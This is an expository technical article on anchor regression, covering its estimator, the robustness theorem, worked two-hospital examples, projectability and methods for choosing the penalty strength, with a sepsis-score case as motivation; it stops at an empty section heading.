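# Anchor regression and robustness bounded by the shifts seen in training

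## What it means to predict under conditions that differ from training

Anchor regression fits a linear predictor that has to work under conditions somewhat different from those in its training data. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019), in *Anchor regression*, built the method from least squares, the standard way of fitting a line to data, and instrumental variables, which economists use to separate cause from correlation. It adds a penalty to least squares for errors that known differences between hospitals, days or experiments can explain. The resulting predictor minimizes the worst error over a set of changed conditions, and the training data determine which changes belong to that set and how large they may be.

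Textbook accounts of prediction usually assume that training data and test data come from the same source. The statistician David Cox objected to this assumption in 2001: "Often the prediction is under quite different conditions from the data." *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (Bühlmann and Ćevid, 2020) quotes his comment at length.

### A sepsis score in other people's hospitals

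Epic Systems, a company that makes software for patient records, offers hospitals a score for the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic trains such models on data from a small number of hospitals. It reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the first version of the sepsis score. (AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a patient who develops the condition above one who does not; chance gives 0.5.) In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) pooled outside evaluations from 11 sites and more than 900,000 patients and found an AUROC of only 0.65, with individual hospitals ranging from 0.54 to 0.72.

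Changed conditions do not explain that whole gap. According to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), the original model may also have done worse because it used antibiotics as a predictor and was compared against outcome labels that were not clinical. But when the study applied one clinical definition of sepsis at four health systems, the original model's performance still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. A newer version, which each site tunes on its own past patients, did better at every site (0.82 to 0.92), but the same score still meant different things at different sites. The threshold for catching 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory.

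*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) uses nine intensive care databases from three continents and lists several reasons why the hospital matters so much: different monitors and record systems, treatment policies, rules about which patients count, and measurement habits. It also gives the example of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure and can be expected to do so in any hospital. Their use also correlates with death, because clinicians give them to the severely ill, but that correlation depends on policy. If another hospital starts the drugs earlier, in milder cases, the correlation weakens, and a predictor that relied on it gets worse.

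### Environments, shifts and risk

An *environment* is a setting, such as a hospital, day, region or experiment, whose data come from one distribution. Bühlmann (2020), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, distinguishes the environments in the training data from the usually much larger collection in which someone may later use the predictor. For example, the training data might cover ten countries, and the larger collection might include every other country in the world. A *shift* is an outside change added to one or more variables, whose effects spread through the system.

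Let Y be the outcome, X the predictors and b the weights that a linear predictor puts on them. The *squared-error risk* of b in an environment is the average of (Y − bX)² in that environment. The *worst-case risk* of b is the largest such average over a stated set of environments or distributions. Calling a predictor robust means little without stating that set. Ordinary least squares also minimizes worst-case risk, but over a set that contains only the training distribution.

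### Three variables and a hidden cause

We need some account of how the data arise to say which changes are plausible. A *structural causal model* is a list of equations, one per variable, each giving the variable as a function of its direct causes plus random noise. If a predictor X affects an outcome Y, and an unrecorded variable H affects both, then H is a *hidden confounder*. In a hospital, H might be the severity of illness, X the dose of a treatment that sicker patients get more of, and Y a later laboratory value that both severity and dose increase.

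Rothenhäusler and colleagues use these numbers:

- H = ε₁
- X = A + H + ε₂
- Y = X + 2H + ε₃

The three ε terms are independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1. A is +1 or −1 with equal probability. It could label two hospitals, the first of which gives more of the treatment. A is the *anchor*, an observed variable that causes the differences between environments and is not caused by anything else in the model.

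The *causal coefficient* is the direct effect of X on Y, which is 1 here. If someone raises X by one unit from outside, Y rises by one unit and H does not change.

Least squares on the training data gives a different number, 5/3. Bühlmann and Ćevid give the general formula for the difference. In this example, it is the effect of H on Y (2) times the covariance of X and H (1), divided by the variance of X (3), which equals 2/3. The difference arises because a patient with a high dose is probably also very sick, and sickness raises Y by itself. The extra 2/3 is useful for forecasting in these two hospitals, and would mislead only someone who took it for the effect of the treatment.

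The anchor A lets us recover the causal coefficient. Average X and average Y each differ by 2 between the two hospitals, while patients are on average equally sick in both. Dividing the difference in Y by the difference in X gives 1. This is *instrumental variables* estimation, with A as the instrument. The usual general procedure is two-stage least squares, which regresses X on A and then Y on the fitted values of X, so that the estimate uses only the variation in X that came from A. Jakobsen and Peters (2020), in *Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE*, credit the procedure to Theil in 1953 and cite work on instruments as early as Wright's in 1928.

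Instruments are hard to find, though. According to *Causality-oriented robustness* (Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb, 2023), an instrument must be independent of the hidden confounders and must not affect the outcome directly. If it is just a label for environments, there must also be more environments than predictors. Hospitals would fail most of these conditions, because they differ in how sick their patients are and in how well they treat them, and the intensive care study has only nine databases for models with 100 to 200 predictors. Anchor regression does not have these requirements, but in general it does not identify the causal coefficient.

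### When the causal coefficient is the best predictor, and when it is not

Suppose a third hospital opens with its own policy, so that A in the equation for X becomes some fixed number t. Nothing else changes. For a predictor with weight b, the error Y − bX works out as

(1 − b)t + (3 − b)H + (1 − b)ε₂ + ε₃,

and the risk is therefore (1 − b)²(t² + 1) + (3 − b)² + 1. With b = 1 the shift drops out and the risk is 5 whatever the new policy. With b = 5/3 it is about 3.22 + 0.44t².

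| Size of shift in X (t) | Risk, least squares (b = 5/3) | Risk, causal coefficient (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.22 | 5 |
| 1 (as in training) | 3.67 | 5 |
| 2 | 5.00 | 5 |
| 3 | 7.22 | 5 |
| 5 | 14.33 | 5 |
| 10 | 47.67 | 5 |

The right-hand column illustrates an observation that Bühlmann traces to the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo, who saw in 1943 that the relation between an outcome and its direct causes stays the same when other things about the system change. Unless b equals the causal coefficient, part of X remains in the error, and a strong enough intervention on X makes that part arbitrarily large. The causal coefficient is therefore the only choice whose worst-case risk over all interventions on X is finite. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023) gives the conditions for this uniqueness in the linear case: the set of interventions must include ones of arbitrary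 strength on every variable except Y. The argument does not determine the weights of predictors that the interventions never shift.

It also assumes that the equation for Y stays the same after the change. Bühlmann divides this into two conditions, that the change does not act directly on Y and that it does not alter the mechanism leading from X to Y. The general assumption, which economists and statisticians call autonomy or modularity, is that each equation is a separate mechanism that stays the same when someone intervenes elsewhere. *Causal Inference* (2025), a comparison of three causal frameworks, notes that this does not always hold in real systems. If a hospital doubles its doses, for example, side effects that were absent at lower doses may appear and change the coefficient.

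As the upper rows of the table show, the causal coefficient has a risk of 5 in the training hospitals, about 36% more than the 3.67 for least squares, because it doesn't use the information X gives about H. The two risks become equal only when the shift reaches twice its training size. Jakobsen and Peters describe the two methods as ends of a spectrum, with least squares optimal if nothing changes and the causal coefficient optimal if X may change without limit. Most real changes presumably fall in between. Rothenhäusler and colleagues make this their main argument for considering the coefficients between the two ends, which anchor regression produces by varying the weight on its penalty.

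The effect of a shift depends on which variable it acts on as well as on its strength. A causal predictor is safe against interventions on X, but not against change in general. Suppose the third hospital keeps the old dosing policies but admits sicker patients, so that the shift t acts on H. Then the risk of the causal coefficient grows by 4t², while that of least squares grows by only about 1.78t². Rothenhäusler and colleagues construct a similar case in which the causal coefficient does worse than least squares at every size of shift.

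### A ball or a set of interventions

There are two common ways to define the conditions one wants to guard against. The older literature is called *distributionally robust optimization*. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) dates it to a 1958 paper by Herbert Scarf on how much stock to order when one knows only the mean and variance of demand. Early work considered every distribution with given moments, including many that ample data would rule out. Much of the later work instead uses a ball centred on the training distribution, with a chosen radius and measure of distance between distributions, and minimizes the worst-case risk over every distribution inside it. With a radius of zero this is ordinary training, and the radius can shrink as data accumulate.

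The ball is attractive because it needs no environment labels or causal model, but distance alone ignores how the variables are related. In the example, a policy that adds t to everyone's dose also adds t to everyone's Y. The Wasserstein distance measures how far one would have to move the data to turn one distribution into another. A Wasserstein ball just large enough to contain this change also contains the distribution in which X goes up by t and Y goes down by t, since both are equally far from the centre. No intervention on X could produce the second distribution, and a predictor that must do well on both will do worse than necessary on the one that can happen. Shen and colleagues object more generally that when real shifts run in a particular direction, a ball wide enough to reach them also contains many irrelevant distributions. They expect the resulting caution to be especially harmful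 to prediction when there are many variables.

The alternative is to include only distributions that interventions in a causal model could produce. The set can then extend further in some directions than in others. In *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning*, Sola, Bühlmann and Shen (2025) contrast a ball, which the analyst specifies in advance, with the causal approach's set, which is derived from the data. In anchor regression, the differences between training environments determine both the set's directions and the unit in which its size is measured. This set fits better than a ball as long as future shifts are of the same kind as past ones and the model's equations still hold. If the equation for Y changes, or a shift occurs in a direction absent from the training environments, the test distribution may lie outside the set, where the guarantee does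 not apply. A large ball might have contained it, but would have reduced accuracy everywhere else.

### Targets and proxies

The quantity in the data often differs from the one people care about. The *target* is what one wants, and the *proxy* is what people measure, learn or optimize in its place. Antibiotic orders in the first Epic model are an example. An order records that a clinician already suspects an infection, which is not the same as the patient developing sepsis. If clinicians at one hospital ordered antibiotics for nearly every patient who was becoming septic and for almost no one else, orders and sepsis would coincide, and no amount of data from that hospital would be enough to determine which of them a score was tracking. In a hospital with other prescribing habits, the two would no longer coincide. A proxy's usual relation to the target can also stop holding when someone pushes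 the proxy to values it never took before, a failure known as extremal Goodhart.

Let D be the difference between a proxy and its target. If D varies slightly across the training environments, an analyst can measure that variation and guard against larger shifts of the same kind. If D is zero throughout training, adding any multiple of it to a predictor leaves every training error unchanged. Two predictors that no test on the training data can distinguish may then differ without limit once a shift makes D nonzero. This leaves open what, if anything, one can guarantee about a proxy that agreed with its target throughout training.

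## Anchor regression: the estimator, the theorem and a worked example

Anchor regression splits the errors into a part that the anchor explains and a part that it doesn't, and weights the two parts differently. This guards against larger versions of the differences between training environments.

### The estimator

Let R = Y − bX be the error of a predictor with weight b, where every variable is measured from its overall average. The *anchor part* of the error, written P_A R, is the best linear prediction of R from the anchor A. If A indicates which hospital a patient is in, P_A R is the average error in that hospital. The remainder, R − P_A R, is the difference between the patient's error and that average.

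Rothenhäusler and colleagues choose b to minimize

E[(R − P_A R)²] + γ E[(P_A R)²],

where E is the average over the training data and γ (gamma) is the strength parameter. For data from separate environments, Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, writes the same objective as the average variance of the errors within environments, plus γ times the average squared mean error. The penalty therefore depends on whether a predictor is right on average in each hospital, and not on how widely the individual errors scatter there. A hospital with unusually noisy measurements gets no extra weight for being noisy.

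Some values of γ give methods that are much older:

- With γ = 1, the two parts add up to the ordinary squared error, so the result is least squares.
- With γ = 0, errors that the anchor explains cost nothing. Statisticians call this *partialling out* the anchor. It amounts to subtracting each hospital's averages from X and Y and fitting a line to what is left.
- As γ goes to infinity, the anchor part has to be as small as possible. If the anchors are valid instruments and there are enough of them, the limit is two-stage least squares, which recovers the causal coefficient. If there are more predictors than anchors, many choices of weights usually make the anchor part zero, and the limit is whichever of them has the smallest squared error.

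Adjusting for the hospital by adding its label as an extra predictor also corresponds to γ = 0. The label then absorbs the differences between hospitals. Bühlmann and Ćevid point out that a large γ does the opposite, since X must then account for those differences.

The formula dates from the 1950s, when the econometricians Theil and Nagar studied K-class estimators, which have a parameter κ (kappa). Jakobsen and Peters show that these estimators are the same as anchor regression with γ = 1/(1 − κ), provided that the anchors are not among the predictors. For example, γ = 5 corresponds to κ = 0.8. Econometricians mainly wanted to reduce the variance of two-stage least squares, which can be very large or even infinite, and were not thinking about changed conditions. *Distributionally Robust Instrumental Variables Estimation* (2024) uses the newer interpretation to explain why K-class estimators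 work well with weak instruments, which barely affect the predictors.

Computing b requires only ordinary least squares on altered data. Regress X on A, call the fitted values Π_A X, and replace X by

X + (√γ − 1) Π_A X.

Anchor regression transforms Y in the same way, then fits a line. When the anchors are hospital labels, the transformation multiplies the distance between each hospital's averages and the overall averages by √γ, while every patient stays the same distance from their own hospital's averages. If the average dose was +1 in one hospital and −1 in the other, then with γ = 5 the averages become about +2.24 and −2.24. Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe the altered data as artificial data from a more strongly perturbed system. If there are more predictors than patients, one can run the lasso (least squares with a penalty on the total size of the weights) on the same data.

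The trick is only for computing the estimate, and the p-values and confidence intervals that regression software prints for the altered data are not valid. Small environments limit how strong the penalty can be, because each hospital's mean error is partly chance, and squaring it keeps the chance part from averaging out across hospitals. Londschien shows that with equally large environments, the effective γ cannot exceed the number of observations in each. With 20 patients per hospital, the effective γ stays below 20 even if one sets γ to 1,000.

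### The theorem

The guarantee applies to data from a linear structural causal model. Stack the predictors, the outcome and the hidden variables in one vector and write

(X, Y, H) = B(X, Y, H) + ε + MA.

The matrix B holds the direct effects of these variables on one another, ε is the noise, and the *shift matrix* M holds the direct effects of the anchors. In the two-hospital example, where A enters only the equation for X, M is (1, 0, 0). At test time, a shift v replaces MA, while B and ε stay the same.

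Theorem 1 of Rothenhäusler and colleagues is that, for every b,

E[(R − P_A R)²] + γ E[(P_A R)²] = the largest E_v[R²] over all v in C_γ,

where E_v is the average under the shift v, and the robustness set is

C_γ = { v : vvᵀ ≼ γ M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ }.

The symbol ≼ compares two matrices, and here it means that along any combination of the variables, the squared size of v is at most γ times the average squared size of the training shifts.

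The training data are enough to estimate the left-hand side, while the right-hand side is a worst-case risk over conditions that may never have occurred. Because the two sides are equal for every b, one can use the training data to estimate the worst-case risk of any linear predictor, however it was fitted. Anchor regression picks the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk.

The proof is short:

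1. Everything is linear, so the error is a weighted sum of the noise and the shift. Solving the equations gives R = wᵀ(ε + v), where the weights w depend on b and B. In the two-hospital example w is (1 − b, 1, 3 − b): adding a unit to X from outside changes the error by 1 − b, adding one to Y changes it by 1, and adding one to H changes it by 3 − b.
2. In training, v is MA. The noise is uncorrelated with the anchor, so the anchor part of the error is wᵀMA and the remainder is wᵀε.
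3. Under a new shift, the product of noise and shift averages to zero. This leaves E_v[R²] = E[(wᵀε)²] + (wᵀv)². The noise has the same distribution as before, so E[(wᵀε)²] equals E[(R − P_A R)²] from training.
4. For any v in C_γ, the definition of the set gives (wᵀv)² ≤ γ wᵀM E[AAᵀ] Mᵀw, which is γ E[(P_A R)²]. No shift in the set can therefore push the risk above the left-hand side of the theorem.
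5. One shift reaches that bound exactly. Writing K for γ M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ, Londschien gives it as v = Kw/√(wᵀKw). With a single anchor, this is the typical training shift enlarged √γ times.

None of this requires knowing B, M or H, because the anchor part of the error measures how strongly the training shifts affect a given predictor, whichever variables those shifts pass through.

The steps rely on these assumptions:

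- The system is linear.
- The change at test time adds something to the variables and leaves the effects in B alone. A hospital where the treatment works differently would have a different B.
- Nothing else in the model causes the anchor, and it is uncorrelated with the noise.
- The new shift is independent of the noise. A hospital that raises doses only for its sickest patients would violate this, because its shift in X depends on H.
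- The noise has the same distribution at test time. A hospital with a less accurate laboratory would violate this.

Jakobsen and Peters consider the crucial assumptions to be that the system is linear and that the anchor is exogenous (nothing else in the model causes it). They also show that the guarantee still holds if some of the anchors are used as predictors. The guarantee requires γ to be fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover estimators that choose κ from the data.

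The original theorem assumed that the noise and the anchor are independent. Londschien's version requires only that they be uncorrelated, so the training hospitals may differ in how variable their patients are. The noise in the guarantee is then the average over all of them. A training hospital that is noisier than average can therefore have a risk above the bound, even if the robustness set contains its shift.

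### What a larger gamma covers

Anchor regression learns its shifts from the training data, but any γ above 1 also protects against shifts larger than those seen there. In Bühlmann and Ćevid's example, γ = 5 covers shifts √5, or about 2.24, times as large as those observed. The robustness set is an ellipsoid, and raising γ enlarges it without changing its shape.

But a larger γ covers larger shifts only within the span of the training shifts, because every v in the set is a combination of the columns of M. If the training shifts have zero size in some direction, multiplying by γ still gives zero, so the theorem does not apply to shifts of any size in that direction.

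The extension to larger shifts also depends entirely on the assumption of linearity. In the example, the average dose is +1 in one hospital and −1 in the other. The theorem gives a risk for a hospital with an average dose of 10 because, under the model, Y still rises by one unit per unit of X at that dose. The training data cannot confirm this if hardly any patients in training received such a dose.

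Setting γ = 1, which gives least squares, also does not necessarily cover every shift that occurred in training, because the bound depends on the average squared shift rather than the largest shift. In Londschien's example, 90% of the data have shifts of ±1 in one predictor, and the other 10% have shifts of ±3 in another. The average squared shift is 0.9 for both predictors, so least squares is protected only against shifts of up to about 0.95 in either. Covering the rare shifts of size 3 requires a γ of at least 10. That γ also covers shifts of size 3 in the predictor that never shifted by more than 1, which makes predictions worse in the common environments.

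### The two hospitals in numbers

The model from the previous section, X = A + H + ε₂ and Y = X + 2H + ε₃, shows what the method gains and what it costs. The anchor part of the error is (1 − b)A, whose average square is (1 − b)², so the objective is (3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1 + γ(1 − b)². Setting its derivative to zero gives

b = 1 + 2/(2 + γ).

The weight falls from 2 with partialling out to 5/3 with least squares and 9/7 with γ = 5, and approaches the causal coefficient of 1 as γ grows. In a new hospital whose policy shifts X by a fixed amount t, the risk is again (3 − b)² + (1 − b)²(1 + t²) + 1:

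| Size of shift in X (t) | γ = 0 (b = 2) | γ = 1 (b = 5/3) | γ = 5 (b = 9/7) | γ = ∞ (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.22 | 4.02 | 5.00 |
| 1.8 | 6.24 | 4.66 | 4.28 | 5.00 |
| √5 ≈ 2.24 | 8.00 | 5.44 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 19.00 | 10.33 | 5.33 | 5.00 |

Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that none of the three older methods is best at a shift of 1.8. If we knew the shift t in advance, the best choice would be γ = t². For t = 1.8, this gives a risk of 4.24, barely better than the 4.28 for γ = 5.

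The theorem applies most directly to the row for √5. With γ = 5, the robustness set contains all shifts in X up to this size, and since no method's risk falls as t grows, the row shows each method's worst-case risk over the set. The lowest is 4.43, for γ = 5. This equals the training objective at b = 9/7, so one could have calculated it from two hospitals in which X had shifted by only 1.

The causal coefficient has a constant risk of 5. This is lower than the risk of partialling out once t exceeds √2, of least squares once t exceeds 2, and of anchor regression with γ = 5 once t exceeds √12, or about 3.46. For general γ, the threshold is √(2γ + 2), well beyond the √γ at which the guarantee ends. Anchor regression's risk rises gradually as a shift leaves the robustness set. At t = 4, almost twice the guaranteed range, anchor regression with γ = 5 is only slightly worse than the causal coefficient,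 and its risk is about half that of least squares. This gradual rise depends on the shift still acting on X alone and on the equations staying linear.

Anchor regression is somewhat less accurate than least squares when shifts are small. In the two training hospitals, where the shift is ±1, its risk with γ = 5 is 4.10, about 12% above that of least squares, compared with 36% for the causal coefficient.

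*Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (2021) points out that least squares minimizes the worst-case risk over shifts up to the size seen in training. Least squares thus already balances performance across the training environments, and anchor regression with γ above 1 extends this protection to larger shifts.

### When the anchor also acts on the outcome or the hidden cause

In the example so far, the anchor is a valid instrument, because it affects Y only through X. Anchor regression does not require this, and any entry of M may be nonzero. The guarantee then covers shifts in whichever variables the anchor moved, which can include Y and the hidden variables.

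Suppose the two hospitals have the same dosing policy, but one admits sicker patients. Then H = A + ε₁ and X = H + ε₂, while the equation for Y stays the same. Sicker patients get higher doses, and both severity and dose raise Y. A difference of 2 in average severity therefore produces a difference of 2 in X and 6 in Y. The anchor regression weight is 3 − 2/(2 + γ), which approaches 3 instead of 1 as γ grows.

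A weight of 3 is badly wrong as an estimate of the treatment's effect, but it predicts very well in hospitals that admit still sicker patients. Its risk is 5 whatever the shift in H, whereas the causal coefficient has a risk of 5 + 4t², or 69 at t = 4. If a new hospital changes its dosing policy instead, the causal coefficient has a constant risk of 5 and the weight of 3 has a risk of 5 + 4t². So the same procedure on the same variables protects against one kind of change or the other, depending on how the training hospitals differed.

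Bühlmann and Ćevid call the limit as γ goes to infinity the "diluted causal" parameter. Like a causal coefficient, it leaves errors whose distribution stays the same under arbitrarily strong shifts, but only for shifts in the span of M. The parameter may not equal any causal effect.

A single anchor that moves several variables protects only against shifts that move them in the same proportions. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give an example in which one anchor moves a predictor by one unit and a hidden confounder by two. The robustness set is a line segment containing only shifts in that one-to-two ratio, so a shift in the predictor alone is outside it at any γ. Adding a second anchor that moves only the predictor turns the segment into an ellipse, which grows with γ until it contains any given combination of shifts in the two variables. This is a reason to include many anchors, but an anchor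 for a kind of shift that won't recur makes the fitted model too conservative.

### The projectability condition

For some data, no predictor has bounded risk as γ grows. Suppose the two hospitals have the same kinds of patients and the same doses, but one hospital's laboratory measures Y one unit too high and the other's measures it one unit too low. X contains no information about this difference, so no weight on X can remove it. The anchor part of the error is ±1 for every b, and the worst-case risk is at least 3 + γ.

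Rothenhäusler and colleagues call the condition that rules this out *projectability*. It requires that the matrix of covariances between A and X keep the same rank when we add the covariances between A and Y as a further column. If E[AAᵀ] is invertible, the condition holds exactly when some b makes the anchor part of the error zero. The shift doesn't affect the error for such a b, so the worst-case risk stays the same however large γ becomes.

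The projectability condition holds, for instance, if there are at least as many predictors as anchors and the covariance matrix of A and X has full rank. One can also test it on data. It is easiest to satisfy when there are few anchors, whereas estimating causal coefficients with instrumental variables takes at least as many instruments as predictors. With nine intensive care databases and more than 100 predictors, some weights will ordinarily make the average error zero in every database, but none of them is guaranteed to be causal.

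Projectability also makes the limit for large γ replicable. Suppose a second study has the same B and M, the same noise up to an overall scale, and different shifts within the span of M. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the limit is then the same in both studies. The least-squares coefficient can differ between them because it depends on the size of the shifts. In the two-hospital example, doubling the difference in dosing policy would change the least-squares weight from 5/3 to 4/3 but leave the limit at 1.

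### Anchor stability

Sometimes every γ gives the same b, and Rothenhäusler and colleagues call such a solution *anchor stable*. If partialling out (γ = 0) and the limit for large γ give the same b, then every γ in between does too, because that b minimizes both parts of the objective and therefore every weighted sum of them.

If anchor stability holds, along with projectability and the assumptions of Theorem 1, and E[AAᵀ] is invertible, then the stable b has the same risk under every shift in the span of M, however large. No other linear predictor has lower risk under any of those shifts. Repeating the regression in a shifted population would give the same coefficients, so there is no trade-off between accuracy in the training population and robustness to these shifts, and the choice of γ doesn't matter.

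Rothenhäusler and colleagues also prove a causal result under additional assumptions. The causal graph must have no feedback loops, and each predictor must have at least one anchor that acts on it directly. The result also assumes *faithfulness*, which means that if two variables are uncorrelated after accounting for others, it is because no causal path connects them, not because several paths happen to cancel out. Under these conditions, an anchor-stable b gives the total causal effects of the predictors on Y, and no hidden confounder affects both the predictors and Y. Economists often compare least-squares and instrumental-variable estimates of the same effect, and the theorem specifies what they can conclude if the two agree.

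Stability alone does not establish that the coefficient is causal or that the risk stays constant as the shift grows. In the example with the miscalibrated laboratories, b is 2 for every γ because b does not affect the anchor part of the error, but the causal coefficient is 1 and the risk still grows with the size of the shift. Projectability fails here, and a test of it would show the problem.

Cancellation is harder to detect. In the example of the hospitals with different dosing policies, the hospital that gives more of the treatment might also do something else that raises Y by one unit, while the other does something that lowers Y by one unit. The equations are then X = A + H + ε₂ and Y = X + 2H + A + ε₃. Partialling out gives b = 2 because severity, H, is a hidden confounder. The limit for large γ is also 2, because the average of Y differs between the hospitals by twice as much as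 the average of X. Every γ therefore gives 2 and projectability holds, even though the treatment effect is 1 and severity still confounds it.

The result about prediction remains correct in this case. As long as both practices change in the same proportion, the risk is 3 however large the shift. But if a new hospital changes only its doses, the risk becomes 3 + t², which could not have been predicted from the stability in the training data. An exact cancellation like this one would be a coincidence, but a near-cancellation can look the same in practice, because estimates from finite samples are never exactly equal. If the anchors barely move X, the estimate for large γ may also be too imprecise to reveal a real difference.

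## Choosing how strong a shift to guard against

The theorem holds for every γ, so it can't be used to choose one. The right choice depends on how large future shifts will be, and the training data only contain past shifts. If γ is too small, the robustness set leaves out shifts that will happen, and if it is too large, the predictor loses accuracy by protecting against shifts that won't.

In the example of two hospitals with different dosing policies, these two mistakes have very different costs. The lowest possible risk under a shift of size t in X is 5 − 4/(2 + t²), which γ = t² achieves. Any other γ adds

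4(t² − γ)² / ((2 + γ)²(2 + t²)).

Suppose an analyst prepares for a shift of 5 by setting γ = 25, and the shift turns out to be 1. The risk is then 4.72 instead of 3.67. If the analyst prepares for a shift of 1 and it turns out to be 5, the risk is 14.33 instead of 4.85. When the actual shift is t, overestimating it adds at most 4/(2 + t²) to the risk, while underestimating it adds an amount that grows roughly with t².

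The extra error from overestimating the shift is limited here only because the new shift acts on the same variable as the training shifts. If the new hospital instead admits sicker patients, a large γ does worse than least squares by an amount that grows without limit. Rothenhäusler and colleagues advise against simply taking the limit for large γ because shifts usually change somewhat in direction, as well as in strength, between training and use.

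### Gamma as a quantile

Rothenhäusler and colleagues also prove a result about γ that requires no causal model. Suppose X, Y and A jointly follow a normal distribution with mean zero. A predictor's mean squared error can vary with the value of the anchor. For any predictor, a given quantile of this error across anchor values equals the anchor regression objective with γ set to the same quantile of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. Anchor regression with γ = 2.71, for example, minimizes the 90th percentile of this error.

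| Quantile of the error across anchor values | γ | Size of shift covered (typical training shift = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| 68% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 2.71 | 1.64 |
| 95% | 3.84 | 1.96 |
| 99% | 6.63 | 2.58 |

The proof is short. With normal data, the errors have the same variance around their mean at every anchor value, so only the mean error varies with the anchor. The mean error is normal with mean zero and variance E[(P_A R)²], so its square is this variance times a chi-squared variable. Adding the constant variance of the errors around their mean gives the anchor regression objective. Least squares, with γ = 1, minimizes roughly the 68% quantile.

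The quantile result applies only to anchor values drawn from the training distribution. Setting γ = 3.84 protects against all but the most extreme 5% of the conditions that this distribution produces, but not against a dosing policy unlike any seen in training.

For separate hospitals, Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove a version that assumes every hospital's shift, including the new one's, is drawn from the same normal distribution. The hospitals must otherwise be alike and count equally in the objective. Even then, a few hospitals give only a rough estimate of the typical shift size. With nine hospitals and shifts along one direction, the average squared shift has a standard error of about 47% of its true value.

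The formula can also be badly wrong when the data aren't normal. In the two-hospital example, the anchor is always +1 or −1, and any predictor has the same risk in both hospitals. Least squares therefore minimizes every quantile of that risk, and setting γ to 3.84 would only increase the error in these two hospitals. Rothenhäusler and colleagues recommend against using the formula in practice. In their data on bicycle rentals, the best γ for the 90% quantile was about 2.

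### Holding out whole environments

The recommended way to choose γ is cross-validation, which means fitting the predictor on part of the data and testing it on the rest. The analyst first picks a quantile, such as 90%, and splits the data so that no anchor level appears in both the training and test parts. For each candidate γ, the analyst fits the predictor on the training part, computes its mean squared error in each held-out anchor level, and takes the chosen quantile of these errors. After repeating this over several splits, the analyst picks the γ with the lowest average quantile.

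Each environment has to be kept whole in the split, because if patients from every hospital were in both parts, the test would involve no new shifts and, with enough data, would favour least squares.

Bühlmann and Ćevid suggest leaving out one environment at a time and choosing the γ that performs best in the worst left-out environment. This is more practical when there are only nine or ten environments, too few to estimate a 90% quantile. But the choice may depend on a single environment. Suppose eight hospitals follow the dosing example, four with a shift of +1 and four with a shift of −1, and a ninth has a shift of +3. With ample data in each hospital, the method chooses γ = 9, because that is the best value for predicting the ninth hospital from the other eight. Without the ninth hospital, it would choose γ = 4/3.

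Refitting on all nine hospitals also increases the size of shift that γ = 9 covers. Including the ninth hospital's shift raises the average squared shift from 1 to 16/9. The guarantee therefore covers shifts of up to 4 from the overall average, although γ was chosen to handle a shift of 3.

Both forms of cross-validation assume that future environments will differ from the training environments much as the training environments differ from one another. This is probably reasonable for another hospital in the same country. It is much less reasonable after a change that affects every hospital at once, because no held-out hospital resembles the new conditions.

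An analyst with outside knowledge about the size of future shifts can skip cross-validation. If a planned policy would shift doses by up to three times the typical difference in training, the corresponding γ is 9.

### Choosing gamma with a statistical test

Jakobsen and Peters propose the *p-uncorrelated least squares estimator* (PULSE), which starts from least squares and raises γ only until a statistical test no longer shows a significant correlation between the errors and the anchors. Equivalently, PULSE picks the coefficients that fit the training data best among all those that pass the test.

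The test statistic is the share of the squared error that the anchors explain, multiplied by the number of observations n. At the 5% level, a coefficient passes if this statistic is at most the 95% quantile of a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are anchors. For one anchor, this threshold is 3.84, which in the quantile result was a value for γ. The coefficients that pass may form an irregular, non-convex region, which would normally make the best one hard to find. But Jakobsen and Peters prove that the solution is a K-class estimator, so a simple search over γ finds it.

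In the two-hospital example, ignoring sampling error, PULSE would choose these values:

| Number of patients | γ | Weight on X |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 1.39 |
| 1,000 | 13 | 1.13 |
| 10,000 | 44 | 1.04 |

The penalty rises because a larger sample makes smaller correlations detectable, even though nothing about the hospitals or their future has changed. A rising penalty suits Jakobsen and Peters' aim of estimating the causal coefficient. If the anchors are valid instruments and there are enough of them, PULSE converges to that coefficient as the sample grows. With weak instruments, many coefficients pass the test, so PULSE stays close to least squares, and in simulations its estimates varied less from sample to sample than those of two-stage least squares.

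PULSE is less suitable for someone who expects moderate shifts and wants accurate predictions, because with enough data it will guard against far larger shifts than they expect. Its test can still be useful for checking the model. If no coefficient passes, which can happen only when there are more anchors than predictors, Jakobsen and Peters take this as a sign that some assumption of the model may be false.

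### A few patients from the new hospital

If some outcomes from the new hospital are already available, one can fit a predictor on the old data for each of several values of γ and keep the one with the lowest error on the new patients. This uses the new outcomes only to choose γ, whereas refitting the model from scratch might mean estimating a hundred or more weights from them.

A small sample can rule out a very bad γ, even if it cannot find the best one. In the two-hospital example, if the new hospital has a shift of 4, the risk is 10.33 with γ = 1, 5.33 with γ = 5 and 4.78 with the ideal γ of 16. With about 5 patients, the expected difference in risk between γ = 1 and γ = 5 is twice its standard error. Reaching the same ratio for γ = 5 and γ = 16 takes about 115 patients, and switching from 5 to 16 lowers the risk by only 0.55.

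The sample provides information only about the hospital it came from, and tuning γ changes the size of the robustness set but not its shape. Variants of DRIG, a method by Shen and colleagues, can adapt more flexibly to the test setting.

### Changing the shape of the set

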